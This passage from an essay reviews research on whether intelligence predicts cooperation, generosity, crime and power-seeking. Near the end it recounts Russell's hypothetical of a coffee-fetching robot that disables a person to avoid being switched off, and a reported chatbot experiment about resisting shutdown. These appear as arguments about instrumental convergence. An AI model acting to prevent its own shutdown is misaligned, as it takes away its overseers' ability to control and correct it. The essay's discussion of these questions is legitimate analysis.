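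Results from other experiments are mixed. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review a study in which twins played 100 rounds against each other, and the pair's average IQ correlated with joint cooperation at 0.31. In an older study of 150 rounds, the correlation was only 0.1 and not statistically significant. Several studies of individual scores found no reliable relation with cooperation. But in a 24-round public goods game, where members of a group decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, Brown University students with higher scores contributed more in the early rounds.

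Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, sorted students by altruism and reasoning ability before they played. Students with higher reasoning ability cooperated less than others in single encounters but more in their first ten-round game. By the later repeated games, experience mattered more than either trait, and all the groups cooperated at similarly high levels. This conflicts with the Warwick results, where experience widened the gap. The difference suggests that lower-scoring players may sometimes just need more time to learn, or an easier game.

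### From groups to nations

Jones extended the argument to whole countries in his book *Hive Mind* (2015). He argues that a nation's average test score matters much more for its prosperity than a person's score does for theirs, and he proposes cooperation as one of the routes. Citizens who are patient and good at keeping long-term bargains might sustain better governments and businesses, which would benefit everyone in the country.

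The laboratory results make this mechanism plausible, but comparisons of national IQs add little support. Countries with higher average scores also tend to have more schooling, better health and more money, all of which can raise test scores and make it easier to cooperate. Prosperity can also pay for schools that raise scores, so the cause may run in the opposite direction. There are fewer than 200 countries to compare, and neighbouring countries share so much history that they are not independent cases. For many poor countries, the available scores come from small, unrepresentative samples and tests designed elsewhere.

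Group averages can also correlate when the same traits are uncorrelated among individuals within each group. For example, there might be two countries where intelligent citizens are no more cooperative than others. If one has better schools, which raise test scores, and more honest courts, which make it safer to deal with strangers, it would have both a higher average IQ and a higher rate of cooperation, even though intelligence has no effect on cooperation in either country. Adding more countries with the same pattern would strengthen the correlation without making it better evidence about intelligence.

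### Kindness or self-interest

More intelligent players seem to cooperate more because they are better at getting what they want, rather than because they care more about their partners. After the games, Proto and colleagues asked students to rate whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do and because it made them feel nice. The two intelligence groups' answers did not differ significantly on either question. Self-reports are weak evidence on their own, but the students' choices are consistent with them. If the more intelligent students had been kinder, they should have cooperated more from the first round, as the agreeable groups did, but they did not. They also cooperated less when the future mattered less and when they learned that their partner had a lower score.

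Better pursuit of self-interest explains these results more easily. It predicts that clever players will cooperate when it earns them more, do so more consistently, and retaliate when a partner defects, without requiring them to exploit anyone. In unsorted sessions of the 2019 study, the earnings of higher-scoring and lower-scoring players rose together and converged, so there is no sign that the cleverer half gained at the expense of the rest. But an exploited partner in this game can retaliate in the next round, which gives even a completely selfish player a reason for restraint that would disappear if the partner could not retaliate.

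Self-interest alone does not fully explain cooperation, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium and players need some reason to aim for the cooperative one. To make predictions, the 2019 paper assumes that people at every level of intelligence aim for a simple, efficient outcome that gives both players similar payoffs. If that is right, ordinary players already shared a fairly decent goal, and intelligence helped them achieve it.

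Players with a different goal could use the same ability differently. A player who cared only about earning more than the partner would gain nothing from mutual cooperation, which leaves both with 48 units, but would get 38 units ahead by defecting on a cooperator. The best strategy for this player would be to always defect, whatever the value of δ, and a cleverer player would follow it with fewer mistakes.

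## One-shot games, giving and voting

In an anonymous one-shot game, the partner cannot retaliate and nobody's reputation is at stake, so players get nothing back for what they give up. If intelligent people care more about others, rather than just being better at looking after themselves, they should give up more than other people in these games. Laboratory studies have found mixed results on whether they do.

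### The laboratory record

Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, paired 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Partners sat in separate rooms and never met. Each chose "green" (cooperate) or "red" (defect). Two cooperators received 3 units each, and two defectors received 1 each. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator nothing. Participants then took a 20-minute pattern test similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices. Among the lower-scoring half, 53% had cooperated, compared with 37% of the higher-scoring half.

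That 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. In an analysis using exact scores, the relation was statistically significant, and the odds of cooperation fell by nearly half with 15 extra IQ points. But the relation came from the lower-scoring half of the sample, and the higher scorers showed no reliable trend.

Kanazawa and Fontaine think that intelligent players better understood how unusual the situation was. Almost nobody in human prehistory dealt with a stranger who could never find out what they had done, so many people may treat an anonymous game as if their reputation were at stake. On this account, some people cooperated because they misjudged their situation, not because they were especially kind. In half of the sessions, the researchers projected a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game. The cooperation rate was 56% in those sessions and 35%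 in the others.

In a dictator game, one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. In *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015) had 98 student dictators in Rome make 24 such decisions with different terms. The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers called dictators "reflective" if they got at least two questions right and "impulsive" if they gave at least two of the tempting wrong answers.

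When giving cost the dictators money, reflective dictators gave away 7.9% of what they could, and impulsive ones 11.5%. When the dictators' own pay was fixed and only the recipient's could change, reflective dictators gave more, at 74% of the maximum compared with 64% for impulsive ones. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara estimate that impulsive dictators disliked having less than the recipient as well as having more, which could explain why they withheld money that cost them nothing to give. Reflective dictators paid little attention to how the two shares compared.

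Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues looked for people who never share in *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014). The title refers to the perfectly rational and selfish person of economics textbooks. Among 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs, 31 kept all the money in every dictator game and every prisoner's dilemma. They had high IQs and tended to deliberate before deciding. Dolan (2014) reports in *Scientists go looking for an actual 'Homo economicus'* that they were also manipulative, socially and economically successful, and satisfied with their lives. Another 39 people were almost as selfish, but they acted on impulse and had a different psychological profile. The first group was only 7% of the sample, so it reveals little about the average intelligent person, but it shows that someone can be intelligent, completely selfish and doing well.

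Other studies find no relation. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara cite work in which school test scores did not predict dictators' giving, and Kanazawa and Fontaine cite a study of Chinese children in which the more intelligent were no more altruistic in three standard games. Reviewers disagree about what a 2002 experiment by Brandstätter and Güth found. One later review lists it as finding no relation, while Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara list it as finding a negative one.

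Studies that find more giving among more intelligent people are no easier to interpret. Millet and Dewitte (2007) used a four-player public goods game in which the group received a benefit only if contributions reached a threshold. Participants first watched other players miss it twice, with 95% and then 98% of what they needed. People who then contributed more than their share were more intelligent than those who contributed exactly their share or less. But those who contributed exactly their share scored slightly lower than those who contributed less, so intelligence did not rise steadily with generosity. Watching two near misses also gave participants a practical reason to contribute extra. *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen and colleagues, 2013) found that students with higher SAT math scores were more generous in the dictator game, while students with higher college grades were more selfish.

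Small samples could produce much of this disagreement. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six common games, and found average correlations between −0.18 and 0.26 for 51 traits. Those traits include direct measures of character, so a much stronger correlation for intelligence would be surprising. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study would need about 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a study with 68 would have about a 13% chance. In a study of 68, a simple correlation must also exceed 0.24 in either direction to be significant, so any significant correlation would be more than twice as large as the true one.

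### Thinking longer and being cleverer

In a separate line of research, experimenters test whether deliberating makes people less cooperative. They make some participants decide within ten seconds, keep them busy with a second task, tire them out beforehand, or tell them to trust their intuition, then compare them with participants who had time to think.

David Rand's meta-analysis *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, that compared cooperation under intuition and reflection. Rand proposed that people form a habit of cooperating in daily life, where they meet the same people repeatedly and cooperation usually benefits them. In his account, people follow this habit when they decide quickly, but when they reflect, they may notice that cooperating won't benefit them this time. Rand found 17.3% more cooperation under intuition when cooperating was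 against a player's own interest, and no significant difference when it could be in the player's interest.

A later meta-analysis included only one-shot games in which everyone chose at the same time. Across 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, the effect of intuition was about 2 percentage points, roughly a third of Rand's main estimate. Most of this effect came from six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason, which participants may have understood as a request to be nice. Without those six, the effect was 1 percentage point and could not be distinguished from zero. If it is real, a single study would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

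Rand's main estimate left out people who missed the time limit, but the later analysis kept them in because people who answer within ten seconds may differ from those who don't. Rand responded that the later analysis found so little effect because it excluded games in which one player moves after the other. Adding those games back did not change its result.

These experiments change how long people think but not how able they are, so even a large effect of deliberation would not show that clever people cooperate less. Thinking time and ability can have opposite effects. Someone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners. An extra minute of thought might likewise make everyone a little more selfish, while clever people remained more generous than others given the same time to think. A high score on the Cognitive Reflection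 Test takes both the ability to solve the problems and the habit of checking a first answer, so Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara's result is weaker evidence about intelligence than a result from a full IQ test would be.

### Donations, votes and cars in Sweden

*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) is the largest study of this relationship outside the laboratory. Elinder and Erixson linked the military test scores of 1.2 million Swedes to official records of their behaviour decades later. The test was compulsory for men, and more than 90% of each year's 18- and 19-year-olds took it. Higher scores led to more attractive posts in military service, so the men had a reason to try. About 3,000 women volunteered for the same test.

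Elinder and Erixson looked at three behaviours:

- giving at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity at least once between 2012 and 2015
- voting in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, in which 45.5% of voters took part
- living in a household that owned a car running on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity at some time between 2007 and 2015

Men with higher scores did all three more often, and the rates rose at every step of the nine-point scale. In the working paper that Elinder and Erixson released before publication, men with the top score were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the lowest score, and more than three times as likely to vote. The final population figures, which Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports, differ from the working paper's by at most one percentage point:

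| Higher probability for each extra SD of ability | All men, published | All men, working paper | Within twin pairs, working paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 40% | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 31% | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases. About 17% of the men gave to charity, so a 41% increase means about 7 more donors per 100 men. For cars, a 14% increase means fewer than 2 more owners per 100.

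The last column compares twin brothers. The working paper used 5,890 pairs and also adjusted for a psychologist's rating of each man's emotional stability, sociability and persistence. In percentage points, the estimate for charity fell by more than a third, and the estimate for voting fell by nearly two-thirds. According to *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026), the published version used 5,786 pairs and attributes about half of the overall association to shared background. The estimates for giving and voting remained statistically significant, but the estimate for cars did not.

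The registers identified twins by their parents and birth quarter, which does not separate identical twins from fraternal ones, so some genetic confounding may remain. Measurement error, which twin comparisons magnify, has the opposite effect and may explain part of the drop, but the working paper reports that correcting for it left the results nearly identical.

Elinder and Erixson cite a study that compared the same elderly Americans over time and found that they gave less to charity as their cognitive ability declined. A fixed trait can't explain this change, but mental decline often brings illness and dependence on others, which could also reduce giving.

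### Why clever people might give more

Theories disagree about whether the link has much to do with kindness. Some hold that intelligence improves people's motives. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested that ethical reasoning is a by-product of an intelligence that evolved for other purposes. Herrnstein and Murray argued in *The Bell Curve* (1994) that intelligent people understand other people's needs and perspectives better. The Swedish data modestly support these theories. In a separate survey of 581 of the men, those with higher scores described themselves as more altruistic, by 0.15 SD for each SD of ability. But people may overstate their altruism in a survey, and the terms of this one did not allow the researchers to check the men's answers against their donations.

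Uppsala University reports that income did not account for the link between intelligence and giving. This counts against another theory, that clever people give more because they can more easily earn the money back. If that were so, their higher incomes should explain much of the link. Education played an important part in the published results, but clever men remained more prosocial than others with the same education.

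Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling in the 1950s and 1960s and put more emphasis on good citizenship. Pupils in the new schools did not grow up to be more generous, tolerant or likely to vote than pupils in the old ones, according to Elinder's *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, the final report of a research project that began in 2019. This is a reason to doubt that the role of education comes from schools teaching civic habits, with clever pupils learning more of them because they stay longer. University may have effects that compulsory school lacks, or people who stay in education may already differ in other ways.

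Costly signalling theory explains generosity as a way to gain a reputation for ability. Suppose that being thought capable is worth 100 to anyone, and that a generous gift costs a capable person the equivalent of 60 but a less capable person 150, because the less capable person would struggle to replace the money. Only the capable person gains by giving, so observers can treat the gift as evidence of ability. Millet and Dewitte proposed this as a reason for intelligent people to be more altruistic. Because the signal needs an audience, the theory can explain why intelligent people might give in public and keep the money in an anonymous game. It fits the Swedish measures less well. Neighbours can see a car, but few people will hear about a gift of 200 kronor or a vote in a European election, and neither takes enough money or effort to be strong evidence of ability. The registers don't record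 who knew of a gift, so they can't be used to test whether signalling explains the giving.

Many prosocial acts also take some organisation. A voter has to remember the date and get to the polling station. Swedish donation records included only donors who gave the charity a personal identity number, so they missed coins dropped in a collection tin. Elinder's report describes a related study of vaccination against COVID-19, which protects other people as well as oneself. Swedes with higher cognitive ability got vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, even compared with their own twins. But the difference almost completely disappeared when people received a pre-booked appointment. If the difference arose because clever people cared more about infecting others, a booked appointment should not have mattered so much. The less able were apparently just as willing to get vaccinated, but less likely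 to do so when they had to book for themselves.

Nobody has run the same test on donations, and the result might differ because most people want to be healthy, but not everyone wants to give money away. Tax savings do not seem to be the main motive for giving either. Donors received 25% back only if their gifts reached 2,000 kronor in a year, and the working paper found no cluster of donors at that amount. It did find a cluster at 2,400 kronor, the yearly total of a 200-kronor monthly payment. A standing payment takes effort only to set up, so a single decision may account for years of these donors' recorded giving.

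The records used for the three measures also leave out most of the ways people help each other, such as caring for a sick relative or repairing a neighbour's roof. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that less intelligent people might be equally or more prosocial in other ways, such as volunteering.

### How both sets of results can be right

Clever people could keep the money in a laboratory and still donate more outside it if they weigh costs and benefits more carefully. Suppose a person values a gain to a stranger at some fraction w of an equal gain to themselves. They will help when

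w × b > c

where b is the benefit to the other person and c is the cost to the helper. The value of w at which helping becomes worthwhile varies greatly from one situation to another:

| Situation | Cost to the helper (c) | Benefit to the other (b) | Helps if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest dictator game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kanazawa and Fontaine's game, partner cooperates | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Yamagishi's prisoner's dilemma, where a gift doubles in value | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
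| Kanazawa and Fontaine's game, partner defects | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Charity whose recipients value money ten times as much | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Dictator's own pay fixed | 0 | any | 0 |

Someone with a w of 0.2 would keep everything in the first four situations, give to the charity, and hand over money that costs nothing to give. Reflective dictators in Rome behaved roughly this way. *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015) reports the same pattern in two further studies. People with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to choose "mild" altruism, which helps another person a lot at little or no cost to the giver. *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* (2017) reports a similar result from an experiment in the United States and India.

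Voting can also pass this test. If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth 100 kronor to each of 10 million people, the expected benefit to others is 100 kronor. At a w of 0.2, that is worth 20 kronor to the voter, which could justify a short walk to the polling station. The benefit is abstract, so intelligent people may be more likely to take it into account, even if their w is no higher than anyone else's.

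Laboratory studies may also miss a weak relation because their participants span a narrow range of ability and their measures are noisy. Only three of Kanazawa and Fontaine's 68 participants had an estimated IQ below 100, while the registers cover almost the full range of ability among Swedish men. A laboratory game usually records a few choices made within an hour, whereas the donation records cover four years.

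The Swedish study is much stronger evidence than the laboratory games about what intelligent people do in ordinary life. The games are better evidence about what they do when helping is expensive and nobody will know, and in those games more intelligent people don't reliably help more. Neither source measures what people do when they can profit by hurting someone. A person with a w of 0.2 would donate to the charity in the table, but would also take 100 kronor from a stranger even if the stranger lost 300, because that loss would count for only 60. If such a person didn't take the money, the reason would be something other than concern for the stranger, such as a rule against stealing or fear of getting caught.

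## Intelligence and crime

Crime records cover cases where people profit by hurting others, and also much harm that profits nobody. Some of the best evidence comes from Nordic military tests, which researchers can link to decades of police and court records.

### Offending by ability band

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) compared the test scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine indicators of offending from official records. The men had taken verbal, mathematical and spatial tests as conscripts, scored on a nine-point scale. Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose. *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015) quotes the main finding, from a sample of 21,513, that men in the three lowest bands were 3.6 times as likely as men in the three highest to have a felony conviction by the age of 21. The pattern was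 similar for all three tests, which counts against an older theory that poor verbal ability matters most.

Stewart-Williams reports in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that men in the lowest band offended slightly less than men in the next one up, and that the decline in offending levelled off or slightly reversed at the top. Thompson suggests that men with very low ability may have carers who supervise them. The top and bottom bands on a scale of this kind each hold only about 4% of people, or some 860 of these men, so a few extra offenders could account for the upturn at the top. The men with the lowest scores are also unrepresentative. A reader of Thompson's post pointed out that Finnish conscripts took the tests at boot camp, so the data omit men who were exempt, chose civilian service or dropped out in the first two weeks.

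Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, found a more definite curve in the American National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, with less offending at both low and high IQs than in between. They used propensity scores, a method that compares people with similar backgrounds but different IQs. They warned that the method may not work well here. If hardly any children from rich families score very low, and hardly any from poor families score very high, there are too few similar people to compare. Some of the curve could therefore be due to remaining confounding. The Finnish and American results differ mainly at the lower end, and both show less offending at high scores than at middling ones.

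The table uses Swedish data from Frisell and colleagues to estimate actual conviction rates. The third column uses their ordinary coefficient (−0.19 per band), and the last column uses the weaker coefficient from comparing brothers (−0.10). Both columns assume an overall conviction rate of 6.6%.

| Ability band | Approximate IQ | Men with a violent conviction | If ability mattered only as much as it does between brothers |
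|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 85 | 11% | 9% |
| 5 | 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 7 | 115 | 2% | 4% |
| 9 | 130 | 1% | 3% |

From the lowest band to the highest, the rate falls about twentyfold in the third column and about fivefold in the last. Even in the lowest band, nearly four in five men have no conviction for violence.

### A steep gradient and a weak predictor

Stewart-Williams writes that intelligence stands "head and shoulders above" poverty, peers and personality as an explanation of crime. But in *Crime and the Bell Curve*, Cullen, Gendreau and colleagues (1997) had concluded that IQ is a weak to modest risk factor, after reanalysing the crime data in Herrnstein and Murray's book and reviewing earlier meta-analyses. They found that a range of other factors had much larger effects, and that many of those can be changed.

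The same data can make the link between intelligence and violent crime look strong or weak. In Sweden, men with a violent conviction scored 0.72 SD below other men on intelligence tests, or about 10 IQ points. Because so few men had a conviction, this gap amounts to a correlation of only about −0.18. Men in the three lowest score bands had violent convictions about seven times as often as men in the three highest, but about six in seven men in the lowest bands had none.

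A steep gradient also does not show that intelligence matters most, because other factors produce steep gradients too. Galloway and Pudney (2011), in *Initiation into crime*, tracked when Norwegians born between 1977 and 1981 were first charged with a crime. Sons of highly educated fathers had a 60% lower risk of a charge for violence than sons of fathers with only compulsory schooling. The risk was still 43% lower after adjustment for the sons' own test scores. Cullen and colleagues have the better case on how IQ ranks against other factors, because they compared them.

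### Family background

Family background appears to explain only part of the link between low ability and crime. In Norway, the peak risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the type of crime. Galloway and Pudney adjusted for many family circumstances, including parents' education and employment, divorce, bereavement and place of residence. The lowest group's risk was still 4.7 times the highest group's for alcohol offences and petty theft, 7.7 times for violence and 9.3 times for more serious theft.

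Frisell and colleagues compared half-brothers as well as full brothers, because these pairs share different amounts of their upbringing:

| Pairs compared | Coefficient within pairs | Expected from measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 | −0.14 |

The last column assumes that the test had a reliability of 0.8. Among half-brothers raised apart, measurement error could explain the whole drop from the ordinary coefficient. Among brothers who grew up together, something else must have contributed, and Frisell and colleagues suspect parenting. For example, parents with lower ability may find it harder to provide a stable home for an aggressive child. Some of the link that remained in the comparison of full brothers may come from impulsivity, which that comparison cannot separate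 from ability.

AlphaGalileo's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* describes a later Swedish study that also compared siblings and followed nearly 500,000 men, some for up to 48 years. Clear thinking appeared to protect against crime even among men whose parents had criminal records. The lead researcher, Sofi Oskarsson, concludes that strengthening children's abilities early could reduce crime, according to Örebro University. The study did not test this directly, because it did not raise anyone's ability.

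### Self-control, school and lawful alternatives

More intelligent people may commit fewer crimes because they think further ahead. They tend to be more patient with money. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* cites large studies in which intelligence correlated at 0.17 to 0.31 with preferring a larger reward later to a smaller one now. Whether impatience leads to crime is less clear. *Value preference in forensic population*, a review of research on offenders, found only two studies that followed people over time, and their results conflict. In one, impatience did not predict new crimes among 213 parolees with drug or alcohol problems, but such a group may include few patient people to compare with.

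Patience, as these studies measure it, probably explains only part of the link between intelligence and crime. If intelligence correlates with patience at 0.25, and patience with crime at −0.20, patience would account for a correlation of about 0.25 × −0.20 = −0.05, less than a third of the −0.18 in the Swedish data. But self-control is broader than patience with money, and better measures of it might explain more.

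Low intelligence may also lead to crime through school. Children who struggle in class may come to dislike school, skip lessons and fall in with others who do the same. In *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993) studied 13-year-old boys and found that the link between low IQ and delinquency remained after adjusting for race, social class and how hard the boys tried on the test. They found no support for the idea that delinquency lowers test scores, and thought it more likely that low IQ leads to delinquency. But school failure can't be the whole explanation because, as Frisell and colleagues point out, IQ is already linked to conduct problems before children start school.

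Galloway and Pudney propose that able people commit less crime because they can expect to earn more lawfully, and so have more to lose from a criminal record. This explanation requires no difference in character or foresight. In a simplified version of their model, a theft brings in 10 units of money, the thief has a 20% chance of getting caught, and a record costs a tenth of all future lawful earnings. A man who expects to earn 300 units over his life has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 6, so he gains from the theft on average. A man who expects to earn 1,000 has an expected loss of 20, so he does not.

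The second man would also expect to gain from the theft if he were clever enough to reduce his chance of getting caught to 5%, because his expected loss would fall to 5. He would expect to gain even at the original odds if the sum were 100 instead of 10. Galloway and Pudney note that if able people are harder to catch, their actual offending should rise, which would weaken or even reverse the link between low ability and crime.

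This model fits theft better than violence, as Galloway and Pudney acknowledge. Yet violence was among the crimes that declined most steeply with intelligence in Norway, and few people consider their future earnings before starting a fight. Lawful alternatives may explain why intelligent men seldom steal cars, but something else, probably self-control or upbringing, must help explain why they seldom assault people.

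### Getting away with it

Detection bias, which arises when some offenders are easier to catch than others, could in principle produce a gradient as steep as the Finnish one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 low-ability men and 200 of 1,000 high-ability men commit a crime. If the police catch 36% of the low-ability offenders and 10% of the high-ability ones, the records will include 72 offenders from the first group and 20 from the second. This matches the Finnish ratio of 3.6 and produces a correlation of about −0.12 between ability and recorded crime, even though the true correlation is zero.

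Detection would have to be very unequal to explain the Nordic results by itself. For serious theft in Norway, the police would have to catch the least able thieves about nine times as often as the most able. Repeat offending makes this even less plausible. Suppose the police solve 20% of a less able man's crimes and 10% of a more able man's. After one crime each, the less able man is twice as likely to have a record. After ten crimes each, their chances of having a record are 89% and 65%, so the less able man is only about 1.4 times as likely to have one.

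Direct tests mostly support the view that people with lower IQs offend more, and are not just caught more often, at least among the young. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared 13-year-old delinquents with and without a police record. The two groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored lower than children who had not offended. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* summarises self-reports of offending from 257 high school students in San Diego, which correlated with IQ at −0.08 for minor offences and −0.16 for serious ones. In a sample of that size, only the second figure is clearly different from zero.

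Older offenders may differ more in how well they avoid the police. Using a long-running American study that followed adolescents into adulthood, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) found in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* that, among people who had committed crimes, those with higher verbal scores were more likely to escape arrest. Frisell and colleagues suggest that less able offenders may also be more truthful under questioning and do worse in court. Detection bias therefore probably exaggerates the link between lower intelligence and ordinary crime without creating it. It could distort the figures for carefully prepared one-off frauds much more, because those offenders give investigators few chances to catch them.

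### People with very high scores

In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson describes a questionnaire that asked people whether they had committed any of 72 offences, ranging from abuse of work privileges to homicide. The 465 people in the high-IQ group had a mean IQ of 148.7, and the 756 controls had a mean of 115.4. The high-IQ group were more likely than the controls to report having offended, and they reported more offences, which Oleson had not expected.

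Taken at face value, this would mean that the decline in crime with rising IQ stops or reverses at the top of the scale. Oleson and Chappell also found that the high-IQ group reported more of eight types of violent crime and more arrests than the controls, but fewer convictions. Commenting on Oleson's book about the study, the criminologist Travis Hirschi attributed the extra offending more to this tiny group's distance from ordinary people than to their intelligence.

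The way Oleson recruited the high-IQ group makes that reading unreliable. Its members came from a society for the top 0.1% of scorers, from elite universities, and from prisons in Britain and the United States. If 10% of them were prisoners and the rest had offended as often as the controls, the group would still look more criminal. People who join high-IQ societies and return a questionnaire about their crimes may also be unusual in other ways. Oleson collected the two groups' answers seven years apart and estimated some people's IQs from their education, occupation or self-reports.

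The controls also don't represent the public well. Their mean IQ of 115.4 is above that of about 85% of people, so the study compares very clever people with clever ones and provides little evidence about the rest of the range. The finding on convictions is harder to dismiss, because recruiting in prisons should have given the high-IQ group more convictions. It is consistent with Boccio and colleagues' evidence that more intelligent offenders are better at avoiding punishment.

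### Crimes that need skill or access

The gradients above come mainly from theft, violence, drugs and drunkenness. Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few to analyse. But ability is most useful for economic offences, and people usually need a position of trust to commit the largest ones.

Differences in access to money can create a misleading correlation in the opposite direction from the one detection creates. Suppose that 1% of less able people and 20% of more able people hold jobs controlling large sums of money, and that 2% of the jobholders in each group steal some of it. Among 10,000 people in each group, there will be 2 embezzlers of low ability and 40 of high ability. Intelligence and embezzlement will be correlated, even though able people are no less honest than others in the same job. A researcher studying honesty would have to compare people with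 similar access to money.

Oleson's survey can't be used to make that comparison. The share of respondents who admitted to at least one white-collar crime rose by about 3 percentage points from each 10-point IQ band to the next. However, the white-collar crimes included copying copyrighted material and forging a signature as well as insider trading and manipulating accounts, and more intelligent respondents may have had more opportunities to commit them.

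Amir, Kallunki and Nilsson (2011), in *Criminal Convictions, Governance, and Corporate Performance*, searched Sweden's conviction register for the leaders of the country's listed companies, people with a great deal of access. They found convictions for 31.3% of 580 chief executives and 21.6% of 3,373 directors, compared with nearly 25% of the whole population. These figures include drink-driving but exclude speeding and parking fines. The researchers had no ability scores.

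The chief executives' rate looks high partly because most of them were men. In Galloway and Pudney's Norwegian data, men were more than three times as likely as women to face a charge between the ages of 15 and 23. If Swedish men were three times as likely as Swedish women to have a conviction, an overall rate of 25% would mean 37.5% for men, and the chief executives would look slightly more law-abiding than other men. The register is therefore not good evidence that business leaders are much worse or much better than the public, and it does not include thefts from their companies that went undetected.

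Computer crime is a more direct test of whether skilled crime attracts skilled people. *High tech crime, high intellectual crime? (2021)* compared the school test scores of 143 cybercriminals caught by the Dutch police with those of 143 other criminals and 143 people with no record. All had taken the test at age 11 or 12. The cybercriminals scored higher than the other criminals but lower than the people with no record. But if the most skilled hackers are also the hardest to catch, the average for all cybercriminals would be higher than for these 143.

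The data don't show whether more intelligent people are more or less likely to commit harm that is planned, lucrative and hard to detect. The large register studies contain few such crimes, and detection bias is probably worst for them. More intelligent people commit less ordinary crime, but that pattern may not hold here. Part of their restraint probably comes from having good lawful prospects and a real chance of losing them, and both matter less as the potential gain grows and the risk of being caught falls. A better study would compare people of different ability in the same kind of job, using audits thorough enough to find thefts that nobody had reported.

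## Manipulative traits and the wish for power

Crime records show what people were caught doing, but not what they wanted. On that question, LeCun told Perrigo that "The desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence at all." Gizmodo quotes a similar remark he made to the *Financial Times*, in which he gave Albert Einstein as a counterexample to the idea that the smartest people want to dominate others. One example is weak evidence about a correlation, but psychologists have measured several correlations that bear on LeCun's claim.

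### Drives and means

LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. In their account, humans want to dominate because they descend from primates that lived in groups, where intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have more offspring. People came to associate intelligence with dominance, although the drive to dominate evolved separately. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they would have no such drive unless someone built it in.

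Some of their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The elephants are the better example, since the two sexes presumably differ much less in intelligence than in how often they fight. Something besides intelligence must explain why the males fight more, though intelligence could still have a separate effect.

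The main reply is that an agent with no drive to dominate can still want power as a means to its goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. Several researchers put this to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In his example, there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the robot presses it, without hatred or any survival instinct.

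LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. In this example, a penalty worth more than 1% of a coffee for pressing the button would change the robot's decision. He also pointed out that designers can correct a bad objective, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the Facebook example supported his own side, because the company had first given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

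LeCun also argued that goals adopted as means are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But orangutans are solitary, so they have few others to dominate and little to gain from doing so. Russell's view would therefore also predict that they don't try. Male orangutans do occasionally fight over females, where winning is useful.

Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher, similarly told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026). He had earlier cited an experiment with a chatbot as a sign that such systems "want to survive like we do." The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then let it read an email about its shutdown. Survival was therefore a means to a goal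 they had given it, so the experiment is weak evidence of a drive like ours.

People also want power as a means to other ends. Someone who takes no pleasure in giving orders may still seek a promotion for the salary, or because the current manager keeps ruining a good project. So even if LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't make people want power more for its own sake, he could be wrong to infer that intelligent agents won't seek it.

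### How researchers measure dark traits

The largest body of relevant data concerns the dark triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) lists a need to dominate others among the features these traits share, though the traits are not the same as wanting power.

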